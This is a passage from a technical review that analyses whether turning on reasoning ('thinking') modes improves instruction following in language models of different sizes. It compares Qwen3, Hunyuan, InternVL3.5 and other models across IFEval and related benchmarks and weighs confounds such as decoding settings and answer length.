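The study's most convincing result is that the same constraints tended to gain or lose from thinking in both Hunyuan and Qwen3, even though thinking raised most Hunyuan scores and lowered every Qwen3 score. The planning figures are probably less exact than they look, since each is an average of only five types and weights rare and common types equally.

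The claim is about complex instructions, and planning constraints come closest to what people usually mean by that. In the table, the smallest model gained the most on them. The effect of thinking was 4.0 points lower for Hunyuan-A13B than for Hunyuan-1.8B on planning constraints, but 2.2 points higher on precision constraints. Senthil Kumar tabulates scores for each constraint class by model size only for Hunyuan, so there are no equivalent numbers for Qwen3.

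If the split is real, the overall effect of thinking depends on a benchmark's mix of constraints. On a test with only planning and precision constraints, the Qwen3 averages imply that thinking would have no net effect at about 1.6 planning constraints per precision constraint, and would help if the share of planning constraints were higher. IFEval has more precision types than planning types, so whether thinking helps or hurts Qwen3 on average may depend as much on the benchmark as on the models.

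Hunyuan's scores call for some caution. Tencent's *Hunyuan 1.8B Instruct*, the model's documentation page, lists IFEval scores of 67.6, 76.6 and 79.3 for the 1.8B, 4B and 7B models, 12 to 18 points above the scores with thinking on in this experiment. A different scoring measure could account for some of that gap. Another possible cause is the pair of tags that Hunyuan models put around their final answer. Senthil Kumar describes removing the trace but does not mention these tags. If they reached the checking program, they would break several precision constraints, such as an exact closing phrase. To produce the split, however, they would have to appear more often with thinking on, and the training format that Tencent describes uses them in both modes.

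### Longer answers explain part of the precision loss

Thinking might make models worse at following precision constraints simply by making the final answer longer. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a forbidden comma, whether or not the model thinks first. A ten-sentence answer would then have no commas about 90% of the time, and a twenty-sentence answer about 82% of the time.

Senthil Kumar measured answer lengths after removing the trace:

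| Model | Thinking effect (points) | Change in median length (words) | Change in mean length (words) | Pairs with lengths within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.52 | +16 | +67 | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.40 | −9 | +34 | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.30 | −2 | +14 | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.55 | −9 | +11 | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.22 | −7 | +21 | 45.7% |

The length of the typical answer hardly changed, except in the 1.7B model. The mean length rose in every model, so a minority of answers must have become much longer.

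To see how much length matters, Senthil Kumar kept only the cases in which a model's two answers were about equally long, then recalculated the effect for each class:

| Maximum difference in length | Cases kept | Planning | Precision | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 | +1.9 |

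When answers are matched by length, the precision loss falls from 8.5 points to about 2, while most of the planning gain remains. Senthil Kumar calls this test a robustness check, not an estimate of cause. It doesn't show that length causes three quarters of the precision loss, because matching removes the cases in which thinking changed the answer most. At the 20% limit, the excluded cases must have lost roughly 14 points on precision constraints for the averages to work out.

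In some of those cases, the failure may have caused the change in length. A model writes a shorter answer if it gives one response when asked for two, or if it doesn't repeat the request as instructed. Matching by length discards these failures even though length did not cause them. Length probably contributes less than the table suggests, though the comma example shows why its contribution shouldn't be zero.

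The larger models' answers changed less in length, so the matched cases also contain more of them. Since the published test pools all five sizes, it can't show whether length explains more of the loss in a small model than in a large one. Senthil Kumar also analyses the traces and the models' internal activity, but more to explain why the classes differ than to measure the size of the effect.

### Greedy decoding may have penalized thinking

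Qwen's *Quickstart* advises never using greedy decoding in thinking mode, because it can worsen performance and cause "endless repetitions." It recommends a temperature of 0.6, which lets the model sometimes choose a less probable token. With thinking off, it suggests 0.7 and doesn't warn against greedy decoding. The use of greedy decoding in this experiment may therefore have put thinking mode at a disadvantage.

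It may also have hurt small models more. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted a response as looping if it repeated the same long run of text at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32B version in 37%. With greedy decoding, another distilled 1.5B model looped in 30%, while its 32B teacher looped in 4%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

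If something similar happened on IFEval, it would lower the small models' scores with thinking on but not with thinking off. That would produce a positive size interaction even if thinking were equally useful at every size. The effect should be weaker than on AIME, because Pipis and colleagues found more looping on harder problems, and writing a poem without commas does not require pages of reasoning.

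Still, some of the Qwen3 results are consistent with looping. Ranking the five models by increase in mean answer length gives the same order as ranking them by how much they lost from thinking, including the reversal at 32B. At 1.7B, two dozen runaway outputs with 1,500 extra words each would be enough to raise the mean by 67 words, and the model's net loss was 19 prompts. Five models are too few to prove much, and ordinary long answers could also create the pattern.

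Some traces are also missing. The five Qwen3 runs with thinking on should contain 4,170 constraints (834 for each model), but Senthil Kumar found valid traces for only 3,868 and does not explain why the other 7% are missing. In those cases, the model may have kept repeating itself until it reached a length limit, without ever closing its trace. A program that removes only complete traces would then leave the reasoning in place and score it as the answer. Senthil Kumar reports a limit of 4,096 tokens for one of the later analyses, whereas the example code in Qwen's *Quickstart* allows 32,768.

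With thinking on, the Qwen3 models score an average of only 1.9 points lower on single constraints. If about a quarter of the constraints without a valid trace failed only because they lacked one, that would account for the whole loss. This is speculation, but the study could rule it out by reporting how many traces ended properly at each model size. In Qwen's own tests, which used sampled answers, the 32B model scored 1.8 points higher with thinking on.

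Greedy decoding does not easily explain all the results. Three Hunyuan models gained from thinking with greedy decoding, although Tencent also recommends sampling, at a temperature of 0.7. Runaway text should also hurt compliance with planning constraints such as word limits, yet compliance with most of these improved. The objection therefore casts less doubt on the split between constraint classes than on the average losses in Qwen3 or the trend from 1.7B to 14B.

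### What remains of thinking when it is off

A model can still reason in its answer when thinking is switched off. Wang and colleagues found this in mathematics and science. Another language model judged answers from Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B with thinking off and detected reasoning in 92% to 100% of them, with no clear trend by size. On one set of AIME problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens with thinking off, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with no thinking mode.

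In a follow-up paper, *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen3-4B's thinking-off mode as a softened form of thinking. They attribute this partly to one set of weights having to produce both behaviours. When they gave each mode its own copy of part of the network, answers with thinking off were shorter and contained fewer words such as "wait" and "hmm" than answers from a model trained the same way without separate copies.

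A model's ability to reason in its answer when thinking is off probably matters little on IFEval. A mathematics answer normally includes some working, and the example that Wang and colleagues print explicitly asks for step-by-step reasoning. An invitation or a poem leaves less room for it. In Senthil Kumar's experiment, the median Qwen3 answer had between 153 and 179 words with thinking off, about the same as with thinking on. If the models had moved their reasoning into the answer, those answers should have been clearly longer.

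Leaked reasoning can shrink the measured effect of thinking, but it would not turn a gain into a loss unless it worked better than the proper thinking trace. It also would not create a trend across model sizes unless models of some sizes leaked more reasoning than others.

Leakage is a bigger problem for comparisons between separate products. *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) reports that several recent models sold as direct-answer versions wrote thousands of tokens of hesitation and partial attempts on AIME problems. The later Qwen3 releases split thinking and direct answers into separate models, and Qwen acknowledges that the direct-answer version may reason unasked on complex tasks. Comparing those two models would not hold the weights constant, and the direct-answer model might still think.

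### Size and training change together

Qwen did not train all the Qwen3 models in the same way. The 32B model went through four stages after its initial training on text:

1. It learned to write long reasoning traces from worked examples, mostly in mathematics, code, logic and science.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers to problems of this kind.
3. Further training on examples with and without traces taught it to work in both modes.
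4. A broader round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following and the correct use of the thinking switch.

The 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models got both modes through distillation instead. They were first trained on answers that larger Qwen3 models had generated with thinking on and off. Then they generated their own answers in either mode, and training moved their probabilities for each token closer to those of a larger model, either the 32B model or a 235B one.

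The Qwen3 trend therefore breaks exactly where the training method changes. Thinking may become less harmful as models grow, and the 32B model may depart from the trend because Qwen trained it differently. Alternatively, the trend among the four smaller models might have little to do with size itself. A 14B model can probably imitate its teacher's use of a long trace better than a 1.7B model can, so its smaller loss may reflect more successful distillation. With only one model above 14B, it is impossible to separate these explanations or rule out chance.

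The third stage may also help explain why Qwen3 follows instructions slightly better with thinking off. The examples without traces included instruction following, creative writing and role-play. The examples with traces came from the first stage's problems, most of which had a checkable correct answer. By the end of the third stage, the model had therefore had more practice following instructions without a trace than with one. The fourth stage could have corrected this imbalance, but nobody has tested whether it did.

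Training is closer to constant across the Hunyuan models. Tencent says it trained the 1.8B, 4B and 7B models with strategies similar to those for A13B, though A13B has a different internal design. Thinking helped the smallest Hunyuan model about as much as the largest.

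## The same switch on harder and less familiar instructions

Thinking lowered the score of every Qwen3 model that Senthil Kumar tested on English IFEval. But those instructions are short, in a language the models know well, and of kinds that developers often train for. Thinking may help more when a request is harder to understand, has conflicting requirements, or asks for something the model has learned to avoid. In most tests of such requests, the effect of thinking is more favorable than on English IFEval. The benefit does not seem to grow with model size, though, and in several comparisons the smaller model gains more.

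### The same models in fourteen Indic languages

In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen3 family from 0.6B to 32B with thinking on and off in 14 Indic languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. They adapted 490 of IFEval's 541 prompts, for example by replacing a US president with an Indian prime minister, and then translated them. One native speaker per language rejected faulty translations. The comparison uses the 321 prompts that remained in all 14 languages, along with their English versions.

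The overall scores below are loose prompt-level accuracy, in percent. They aren't labeled by thinking mode, but they show how much harder the Indic prompts are.

| Model | English | Average of 14 Indic languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4 | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.4 | 37.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 62.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.8 | 71.1 | 16.7 |
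| Qwen3-32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.4 |

Jayakumar and colleagues report the effect of thinking mainly as a change in this gap, which they write as a fraction, so 25.5 points becomes 0.255. Thinking narrowed the gap at nearly every size. For the 0.6B model, the gap barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.35, and they suggest that a model with fewer than a billion parameters may be too small to make use of thinking. They describe the benefit as constant across model sizes and say thinking raised the scores themselves by about 5 to 8 points.

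At first sight this supports a weak version of the claim about size, with a threshold somewhere below 1.7B. But the gap is a poor measure of whether thinking helps, because it mixes two effects:

narrowing of the gap = thinking effect in Indic languages − thinking effect in English

If thinking adds 6 points in both Hindi and English, the gap between them stays the same. The gap would narrow by 2 points if thinking lowered the English score by 2 points and left the Hindi score unchanged, even though thinking helped in neither language. The flat result at 0.6B therefore shows only that the two effects were about equal. Thinking could have had no effect, or it could have raised the 0.6B model's scores by several points in every language.

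The 0.6B figures are uncertain for other reasons too. Neither 0.36 nor 0.35 matches the gap of 0.396 in the overall scores, so the two sets of results must use different averages or settings. The English half of the gap also depends on only 321 prompts. If thinking changes the 0.6B model's result on a fifth of them, as it did for the 1.7B model in Senthil Kumar's experiment, the English effect alone has a standard error of about 2.5 points, which is much larger than the one-point change in the gap.

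The results for the other sizes are more useful for testing the claim that thinking helps large models but not small ones. If every model from 1.7B to 32B gains between 5 and 8 points, the gains of any two of them differ by at most about 3 points. For the claim to hold, small models must gain nothing, but a 1.7B model is small by any current standard and would gain at least 5 points.

Thinking helps the larger model more if one measures the share of failures removed rather than the points gained. On Indic prompts, a gain of 6 points would remove about a tenth of the 1.7B model's failures and about a fifth of the 32B model's, because the larger model fails less often.

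### Why Qwen3 could lose in English and gain in Hindi

The set-ups differ in ways that could affect whether thinking appears to help or hurt. Senthil Kumar used all 541 prompts and strict scoring. Jayakumar and colleagues dropped 220 prompts, which may have changed the mix of planning and precision constraints. They also used loose scoring, which would hide the effect if thinking tends to make models add an unwanted opening line.

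But these differences can't explain why the gap narrowed. The English and Indic scores in that comparison come from the same prompts and scoring rules, so a narrower gap means thinking improved the Indic answers more than the English ones. Greedy decoding doesn't explain it either, since both experiments used it. If greedy decoding does reduce the benefit of thinking, the Indic gains may be understated.

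Part of the explanation is probably that the Indic prompts left more room to improve, since Qwen3-8B failed about 37% of them and 12% of the English ones. A model may also need to do more work to establish what an Indic prompt requires. For example, constraints on capital letters make sense only for an answer in English, so the translated prompts include an instruction to respond in English. Models often answered in the language of the prompt anyway, or wrote in English without the required capitals. The gap between Hindi and English prompts was 0.28 on this group of constraints, compared with 0.11 to 0.16 on the others.

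Choosing which language to answer in during a reasoning trace, before the answer begins, could prevent many such failures. This is a guess, because Jayakumar and colleagues do not break down the gain from thinking by type of constraint. They also tested thinking in only one model family, Qwen3, and another might behave differently, as Hunyuan did in English.

### Smaller judges gain more

The clearest evidence against the claim comes from the judge models in *Multi-Crit*. Each judge sees an image, a question about it and two responses, and must pick the response that is better on one given criterion, such as clarity or factual accuracy. People often prefer one response for its detail and the other for its accuracy, so a judge that always picks its overall favourite will get many of these judgments wrong. The task resembles instruction following in that the model must apply a stated requirement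 and disregard everything else.

The effect of thinking was tested in two model families. InternVL3.5 has a built-in thinking mode that the system prompt turns on or off, so the comparison at each size uses the same weights. Qwen3-VL comes as separately trained Instruct and Thinking models. The table shows the effect of thinking in points. "Open-ended" covers tasks such as describing an image, and "reasoning" covers problems with a checkable answer.

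| What the judge got right | InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single criteria, open-ended | +1.95 | −0.26 | +6.45 | −0.61 |
| Single criteria, reasoning | +3.89 | −1.55 | +13.78 | +2.46 |
| Every criterion for a prompt, open-ended | +1.67 | +1.00 | +6.36 | −1.33 |
| Every criterion for a prompt, reasoning | +4.76 | −3.18 | +22.22 | +3.97 |
| Conflicting criteria, open-ended | +7.39 | −2.20 | +18.97 | −0.20 |
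| Conflicting criteria, reasoning | +10.32 | 0.00 | +32.03 | +4.63 |

The smaller judge gains more in all 12 comparisons, so every size interaction is negative. The rows aren't independent, because they come from scoring the same judgments in different ways, and some of the differences are tiny. There are only 126 reasoning prompts, so the +4.76 for InternVL3.5-8B is a difference of six prompts, and the −3.18 for the 38B model is a difference of four.

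The results on conflicting criteria are more informative. They cover pairs of criteria on which people preferred different responses, and the judge has to get both right. Thinking gave InternVL3.5-8B a net gain of 37 of the 501 such pairs in the open-ended tasks and 29 of the 281 in the reasoning tasks. On the open-ended pairs, its accuracy rose from 24.95% without thinking, almost exactly the 25% expected from random guessing on each criterion, to 32.3% with it.

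The 38B model got 35.9% of those pairs right without thinking, so the small judge was still less accurate. The explanation in *Multi-Crit* is that a larger model can already separate the criteria without a written trace, while a smaller one needs the trace to do it. That would reverse the usual argument that small models are too weak to benefit from thinking, since they would need it more than large ones.

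The largest gains in the table come from Qwen3-VL. On single criteria in the reasoning tasks, its 8B Thinking model beat the Instruct version by 13.8 points, while turning thinking on in InternVL3.5-8B added 3.9 points. Some of the extra 10 points could come from differences in training between the two Qwen3-VL models, and some from differences between the families. The InternVL3.5 results are therefore better evidence of the effect of thinking itself, and they also show gains, though smaller ones.

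How a model learns to reason also seems to matter for judging. *Multi-Crit* includes three models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and charts. They became better at those tasks but worse at noticing and resolving conflicts between criteria. So a model can learn to reason well in one area without learning to keep separate requirements apart.

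### Thinking and exact characters

Working with individual characters is hard in a different way. A token usually contains several letters, so the model's input does not directly show how a word is spelled. In *SyntaxBench*, models must count characters, find a letter, recognize palindromes, pick the longest string, calculate how many edits turn one string into another, and copy out the text between two positions in a document. Half the inputs are English and half are random. The model must answer in JSON, a structured data format.

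On palindromes, turning thinking on could help or hurt Qwen3.6-27B, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 95.5 | +3.6 |
| One | 89.9 | 81.9 | −8.0 |
| Four | 95.2 | 88.6 | −6.6 |

The loss with four examples is not noise, because the published odds ratio and scores imply that thinking made 55 of the 800 answers wrong and corrected only 2. Almost all of the loss was on real palindromes, which the model recognized 90.75% of the time with thinking off and 77.25% with thinking on. It rejected nearly every non-palindrome in both modes. Faulty JSON did not cause the loss either, because the program could read every answer.

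It is less clear why examples should reverse the effect. Each example shows a question followed by a bare answer, which may encourage the model to cut its reasoning short, but *SyntaxBench* does not test this. The reversal occurred in one model on one task, but it shows that comparing studies with different prompts can be misleading. With four examples, thinking changed Qwen3.6-27B's scores on the other tasks by between −3.0 and +2.0 points.

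Gemma4-31B may have scored nearly the same in both modes because it never thought, rather than because of a ceiling effect. With four examples, its scores for counting characters, finding letters and picking the longest string are identical in the two modes, on both English and random inputs. The log records an average of zero thinking tokens with thinking on, but it may be faulty, because it also records zero for GPT-OSS-20B, which the study ran only in thinking mode. Gemma's edit-distance score did differ by 2 points between modes, so the setting changed something. Its nearly equal scores are still only weak evidence that thinking makes no difference in a large model.

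*SyntaxBench* also cites DeepSeek-R1-32B as a model that thinking helps, but the model still reasons in the "non-thinking" setting, which only stops the software from recording the trace separately. With four examples, the scoring program could not read nearly 38% of the answers in that setting. Cleaner output may therefore explain much of the higher score with thinking "on".

These results can't show whether the effect of thinking depends on model size, because the two models with a usable thinking switch have 27 and 31 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3.5 models ran only with thinking off. The palindrome result does show that thinking can make even a fairly large model worse at a task that demands exactness.

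### Instructions that go against habit

Some instructions are easy to understand but hard to follow because training has taught the model to do the opposite. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains instructions that go against habits training examples usually reinforce, such as giving correct answers and formatting them tidily. One asks for varied advice without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Others ask for deliberately wrong answers to simple questions.

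The benchmark has 506 questions in English and 506 in Chinese, divided into eight types. Language models judge the answers, with a different judge and prompt for each type. After several rounds of adjustment, their verdicts matched human experts' 98% of the time.

Three pairs of models allow a rough comparison of thinking with direct answers. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B each have an Instruct and a Thinking version, and DeepSeek-V3 and R1 form the third pair. All three pairs involve different weights. The English scores, in percent, are:

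| Type of instruction | Qwen3-30B: Instruct → Thinking | Qwen3-235B: Instruct → Thinking | DeepSeek: V3 → R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 30.4 → 49.2 (+18.8) | 40.3 → 54.2 (+13.9) | 39.6 → 50.0 (+10.4) |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 14.3 → 57.4 (+43.0) | 21.9 → 58.4 (+36.6) | 33.0 → 73.1 (+40.2) |
| Intentional flaws in the text | 14.0 → 47.3 (+33.3) | 35.7 → 56.6 (+20.9) | 33.3 → 39.5 (+6.2) |
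| Counterfactual answers | 45.7 → 72.2 (+26.5) | 51.9 → 68.5 (+16.7) | 51.2 → 69.1 (+17.9) |
| Instructions that change partway | 39.5 → 60.5 (+21.0) | 59.3 → 64.8 (+5.6) | 39.5 → 51.9 (+12.3) |
| "Instructional induction" | 38.1 → 47.6 (+9.5) | 46.8 → 40.3 (−6.5) | 42.4 → 48.1 (+5.6) |
| Question correction | 27.0 → 11.1 (−15.9) | 34.8 → 5.9 (−28.9) | 37.8 → 18.5 (−19.3) |

The table omits the results for code without comments and for unconventional formatting because it is unclear which results belong to which type. The published overall scores add up only if those two column labels are swapped.

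The overall gains are large compared with any on English IFEval. With 506 questions, the sampling error on the difference between two scores is about 3 points or less, and the smallest gain is more than three times that. The biggest improvement is on instructions that ask for deliberately incorrect answers. Training has made the correct fact the most probable continuation, so a model that answers at once tends to give it. Thinking first lets the model identify the request for a wrong answer and choose one before starting its answer. Li and colleagues saw something similar in the cover letter that had to end without a full stop.

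Question correction shows the opposite result in all three pairs. Unlike training questions, which are normally accurate and have a reasonable answer, these questions are inaccurate or have no reasonable answer. The 235B Instruct model handled about 16 of the 45 English questions correctly, and the Thinking model about 3. Models that learned to reason on problems with a known answer may keep looking for one when they should point out that the question is flawed.

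Some reasoning models largely avoid that failure. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 65.9% on question correction, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 62.6%, both far above any of the Instruct models in the table. But GPT-OSS-120B scored only 32.6% on deliberately incorrect answers, where the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models did much better. Reasoning models can therefore have opposite weaknesses, which suggests that training determines which habits a model can overcome by thinking.

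The gain is 4.8 points smaller in the larger Qwen3 pair. This size interaction has a sampling error of about 4.4 points if the four scores are independent, so it could easily be chance. It also varies by type, and the larger pair loses more on question correction. On these instructions, the version of the model (Thinking or Instruct) mattered more than its size. The 30B Thinking model outscored the 235B Instruct model by 9 points, even though it uses only 3 billion parameters for each token.

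Some of these gains may come from separate training, and only a comparison of the same weights with thinking on and off could show how much. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, which has a thinking switch, but they report only one English score for it, 47.0%, rather than one for each setting.

### Direction by task and size

Only the tests with Indic prompts and InternVL3.5 judges compare models of different sizes while keeping each model's weights the same. The benefit of thinking, measured in points, does not grow with model size in either test, except possibly for the 0.6B model.

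| Test | Models | Design | Thinking effect | Size interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic instructions (Jayakumar and colleagues) | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Same weights | Gain of about 5 to 8 points | Near zero from 1.7B up; unclear at 0.6B |
| Judging by criteria (*Multi-Crit*) | InternVL3.5, 8B and 38B | Same weights | Gain at 8B; small and mixed at 38B | Negative |
| Judging by criteria (*Multi-Crit*) | Qwen3-VL, 8B and 32B | Separately trained | Large gain at 8B; at 32B, gain only on reasoning tasks | Negative |
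| Palindromes (*SyntaxBench*) | Qwen3.6-27B | Same weights | Gain without examples; loss with one or four | Not measured |
| Character tasks (*SyntaxBench*) | Gemma4-31B | Same weights, but thinking may not have run | Almost none | Not measured |
| Instructions against habit (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3, 30B and 235B | Separately trained | Gain overall; loss on question correction | −4.8, within sampling error |
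| Instructions against habit (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, 671B | Separately trained | Gain overall; loss on question correction | Not measured |

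## Scores that developers publish for small and large models

Some developers publish IFEval scores for their models with thinking on and off. These scores cover models from 0.6 to 253 billion parameters, a wider range than any independent test. They don't support the claim that thinking helps large models but not small ones. In the largest set, Qwen's, the two smallest models gain the most from thinking.

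### Thinking effects sorted by size

Qwen's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores both with and without thinking for models of eight sizes. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) does the same for three models that the company built from Meta's Llama models. A line in the system prompt turns their thinking on or off. Hugging Face lists both scores for its 3B model, SmolLM3.

Qwen also tested other models, so readers can compare thinking-only models with ordinary ones of the same size. Most of the thinking-only models are distillations of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ is an earlier reasoning model from Qwen. The two models in each pair have separate weights.

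The last column gives the effect on Multi-IF, which tests instruction following in eight languages.

| Size | Model or pair | Weights | IFEval: off → on | IFEval effect | Multi-IF effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Qwen3 | Same | 54.5 → 59.2 | +4.7 | +2.8 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, R1 distillation | Separate | 42.5 → 39.9 | −2.6 | −6.9 |
| 1.7B | Qwen3 | Same | 68.2 → 72.5 | +4.3 | +6.5 |
| 3B | SmolLM3 | Same | 76.7 → 71.2 | −5.5 | |
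| 4B | Qwen3 | Same | 81.2 → 81.9 | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 8B | Qwen3 | Same | 83.0 → 85.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 8B | Llama-Nemotron | Same | 82.1 → 79.3 | −2.8 | |
| 8B | Llama 3.1, R1 distillation | Separate | 75.0 → 59.0 | −16.0 | −25.1 |
| 14B | Qwen3 | Same | 84.8 → 85.4 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5, R1 distillation | Separate | 81.0 → 72.6 | −8.4 | −25.7 |
| 30B | Qwen3 (3B active) | Same | 83.7 → 86.5 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
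| 32B | Qwen3 | Same | 83.2 → 85.0 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5, R1 distillation | Separate | 79.5 → 72.5 | −7.0 | −31.9 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5, QwQ | Separate | 79.5 → 83.9 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| 49B | Llama-Nemotron | Same | 89.0 → 89.2 | +0.2 | |
| 235B | Qwen3 (22B active) | Same | 83.2 → 83.4 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| 253B | Llama-Nemotron | Same | 89.5 → 88.9 | −0.6 | |
| 671B | DeepSeek-V3, R1 (37B active) | Separate | 86.1 → 83.3 | −2.8 | +12.1 |

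("Active" parameters are those a model uses for each token. The IFEval figures are strict prompt-level accuracy, except that NVIDIA reports strict instruction-level accuracy and Hugging Face doesn't specify the measure.)

Only Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron have scores with and without thinking from the same weights at more than one size, and neither family fits the claim. Qwen3 contradicts it, because thinking helps at every size and helps the smallest models most. In Llama-Nemotron, thinking hurts the 8B model and makes almost no difference to the two larger ones. Its effect is 2.2 points more favorable at 253B than at 8B, which is the direction the claim predicts, but the claim also requires the large model to improve. SmolLM3 scores lower with thinking, which is consistent with the claim about small models, but there is no larger model in its family to compare.

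The Qwen3 trend isn't certain. A straight line fitted to the eight IFEval effects falls by about 0.45 points for each doubling in model size, whereas in Senthil Kumar's test of the same family it rises by 0.4 points. If Qwen's runs were about as noisy as Senthil Kumar's, the standard error is roughly 0.25 points, so the fall is a little under two standard errors. The overall gain is less likely to be chance, because all eight effects are positive on both benchmarks.

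Small models also gain more from thinking than large ones on Multi-IF, although the gain peaks at 1.7B rather than 0.6B. Qwen reports separate results for several languages. The 1.7B model gains 8.1 points in Spanish, 6.5 in French and 6.1 in Portuguese, while the 32B model gains 2.6, 0.9 and 3.0 in the same languages.

Training matters more than size among the separately trained pairs. At 32B, QwQ scores 4.4 points above the ordinary Qwen2.5 model on IFEval, while the R1 distillation scores 7.0 points below it. The 11-point gap between these two thinking-only models is larger than any difference between sizes in Qwen3 or Llama-Nemotron.

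### How much room the large models had

With thinking off, the 0.6B Qwen3 model failed 45.5% of IFEval's prompts and the 32B model only 16.8%, so the larger model had less room to improve. The share of failures that thinking removed allows for this:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 30B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures removed on IFEval | 10% | 14% | 4% | 12% | 4% | 17% | 11% | 1% |
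| Failures removed on Multi-IF | 4% | 12% | 13% | 6% | 7% | 5% | 8% | 6% |

On IFEval, thinking no longer helps the small models much more than the large ones, and the 0.6B and 32B models benefit about equally. This weakens the case that thinking helps small models more, but it doesn't support the original claim that thinking helps large models and not small ones. The 1.7B model still benefits at least as much as the 32B on both tests, and the largest model benefits least on IFEval.

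The ceiling on scores doesn't explain why thinking helped the 235B model so little either. That model scored 83.4% with thinking on, while OpenAI's o1 scored 92.6% in the same comparison, so at least nine more points were attainable. The two larger Llama-Nemotron models had less room to improve, since they scored around 89% and the best ordinary Llama model in NVIDIA's tables scored 92.1%.

A bigger problem may be that IFEval hardly distinguishes Qwen3's larger models. With thinking off, the 8B model scores 83.0% and the 235B model 83.2%, even though the latter has almost thirty times as many parameters. IFEval is therefore poorly suited to detecting whether thinking works better in the larger model.

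### The same models give opposite results elsewhere

Senthil Kumar found a loss in every Qwen3 model for which Qwen reports a gain. Hugging Face also ran two of these models, to compare them with SmolLM3, and got a third set of results:

| IFEval: off → on | Qwen | Senthil Kumar | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 → 72.5 (+4.3) | 62.5 → 59.0 (−3.5) | 74.0 → 74.2 (+0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.2 → 81.9 (+0.7) | 73.0 → 70.6 (−2.4) | 68.9 → 85.4 (+16.5) |
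| Qwen3-8B | 83.0 → 85.0 (+2.0) | 75.1 → 73.8 (−1.3) | |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 → 85.4 (+0.6) | 76.5 → 76.0 (−0.6) | |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 → 85.0 (+1.8) | 76.2 → 73.9 (−2.2) | |

The size interaction between the 1.7B and 4B models is −3.6 points in Qwen's scores, +1.1 in Senthil Kumar's and +16.3 in Hugging Face's. The Hugging Face figure would strongly support the claim about size if taken alone, but it depends almost entirely on the 4B model's oddly low score of 68.9% with thinking off. That is lower than the 1.7B model's score. If the 4B model had scored 81.2% with thinking off, as it did in Qwen's test, its thinking effect would have been +4.2 points. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than a real 16-point benefit.

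Qwen and Senthil Kumar both report strict prompt-level accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain their disagreement. Their methods do differ in at least three ways:

- **Sampling.** Qwen used its recommended temperatures, while Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding in both modes.
- **Repetition.** With thinking off, Qwen applied a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared in the output. On IFEval it applied no such penalty with thinking on.
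- **Output length.** Qwen allowed 32,768 tokens per response, while Senthil Kumar's limit may have been much lower.

The presence penalty could have inflated the effect of thinking on Qwen's scores. Some IFEval constraints require repetition, such as using a keyword several times or copying the request word for word, and the penalty discourages this. If it lowered the scores with thinking off, part of the apparent gain from thinking would come from removing the penalty. It can't have lowered them much, though, because Qwen's scores with thinking off are still 6 to 8 points higher than Senthil Kumar's.

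The scores differ even with thinking off, when greedy decoding is a less plausible cause of poor scores, so something else in the set-ups must matter, perhaps the template or the checking program. With thinking on, the gap grows to between 9 and 14 points and is widest for the 1.7B model. This pattern is consistent with greedy decoding or a short output limit damaging small models' traces most, but neither test isolates the cause.

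NVIDIA's decoding also differed between modes. It sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with thinking on and used greedy decoding with thinking off, averaging up to 16 answers per prompt. These settings are reasonable for getting the best results from each mode, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of thinking because the change in decoding could also affect the scores.

### Training on the constraints in the test

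Training a model on IFEval-style constraints can also change how thinking affects its score. For its 49B and 253B models, NVIDIA generated prompts with one to ten instructions each, checked the answers with a program similar to IFEval's, and used the result as the reward in a short round of reinforcement learning. It instead gave the 8B model two rounds of training on preferred and rejected answers, the second aimed at instruction following. Qwen's last stage of reinforcement learning also used rule-based rewards for instruction following.

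Both companies published scores from before and after this later training, so one can see how the thinking effect changed:

| Model | Test | Thinking effect before | Thinking effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | IFEval | 0.0 | −2.8 |
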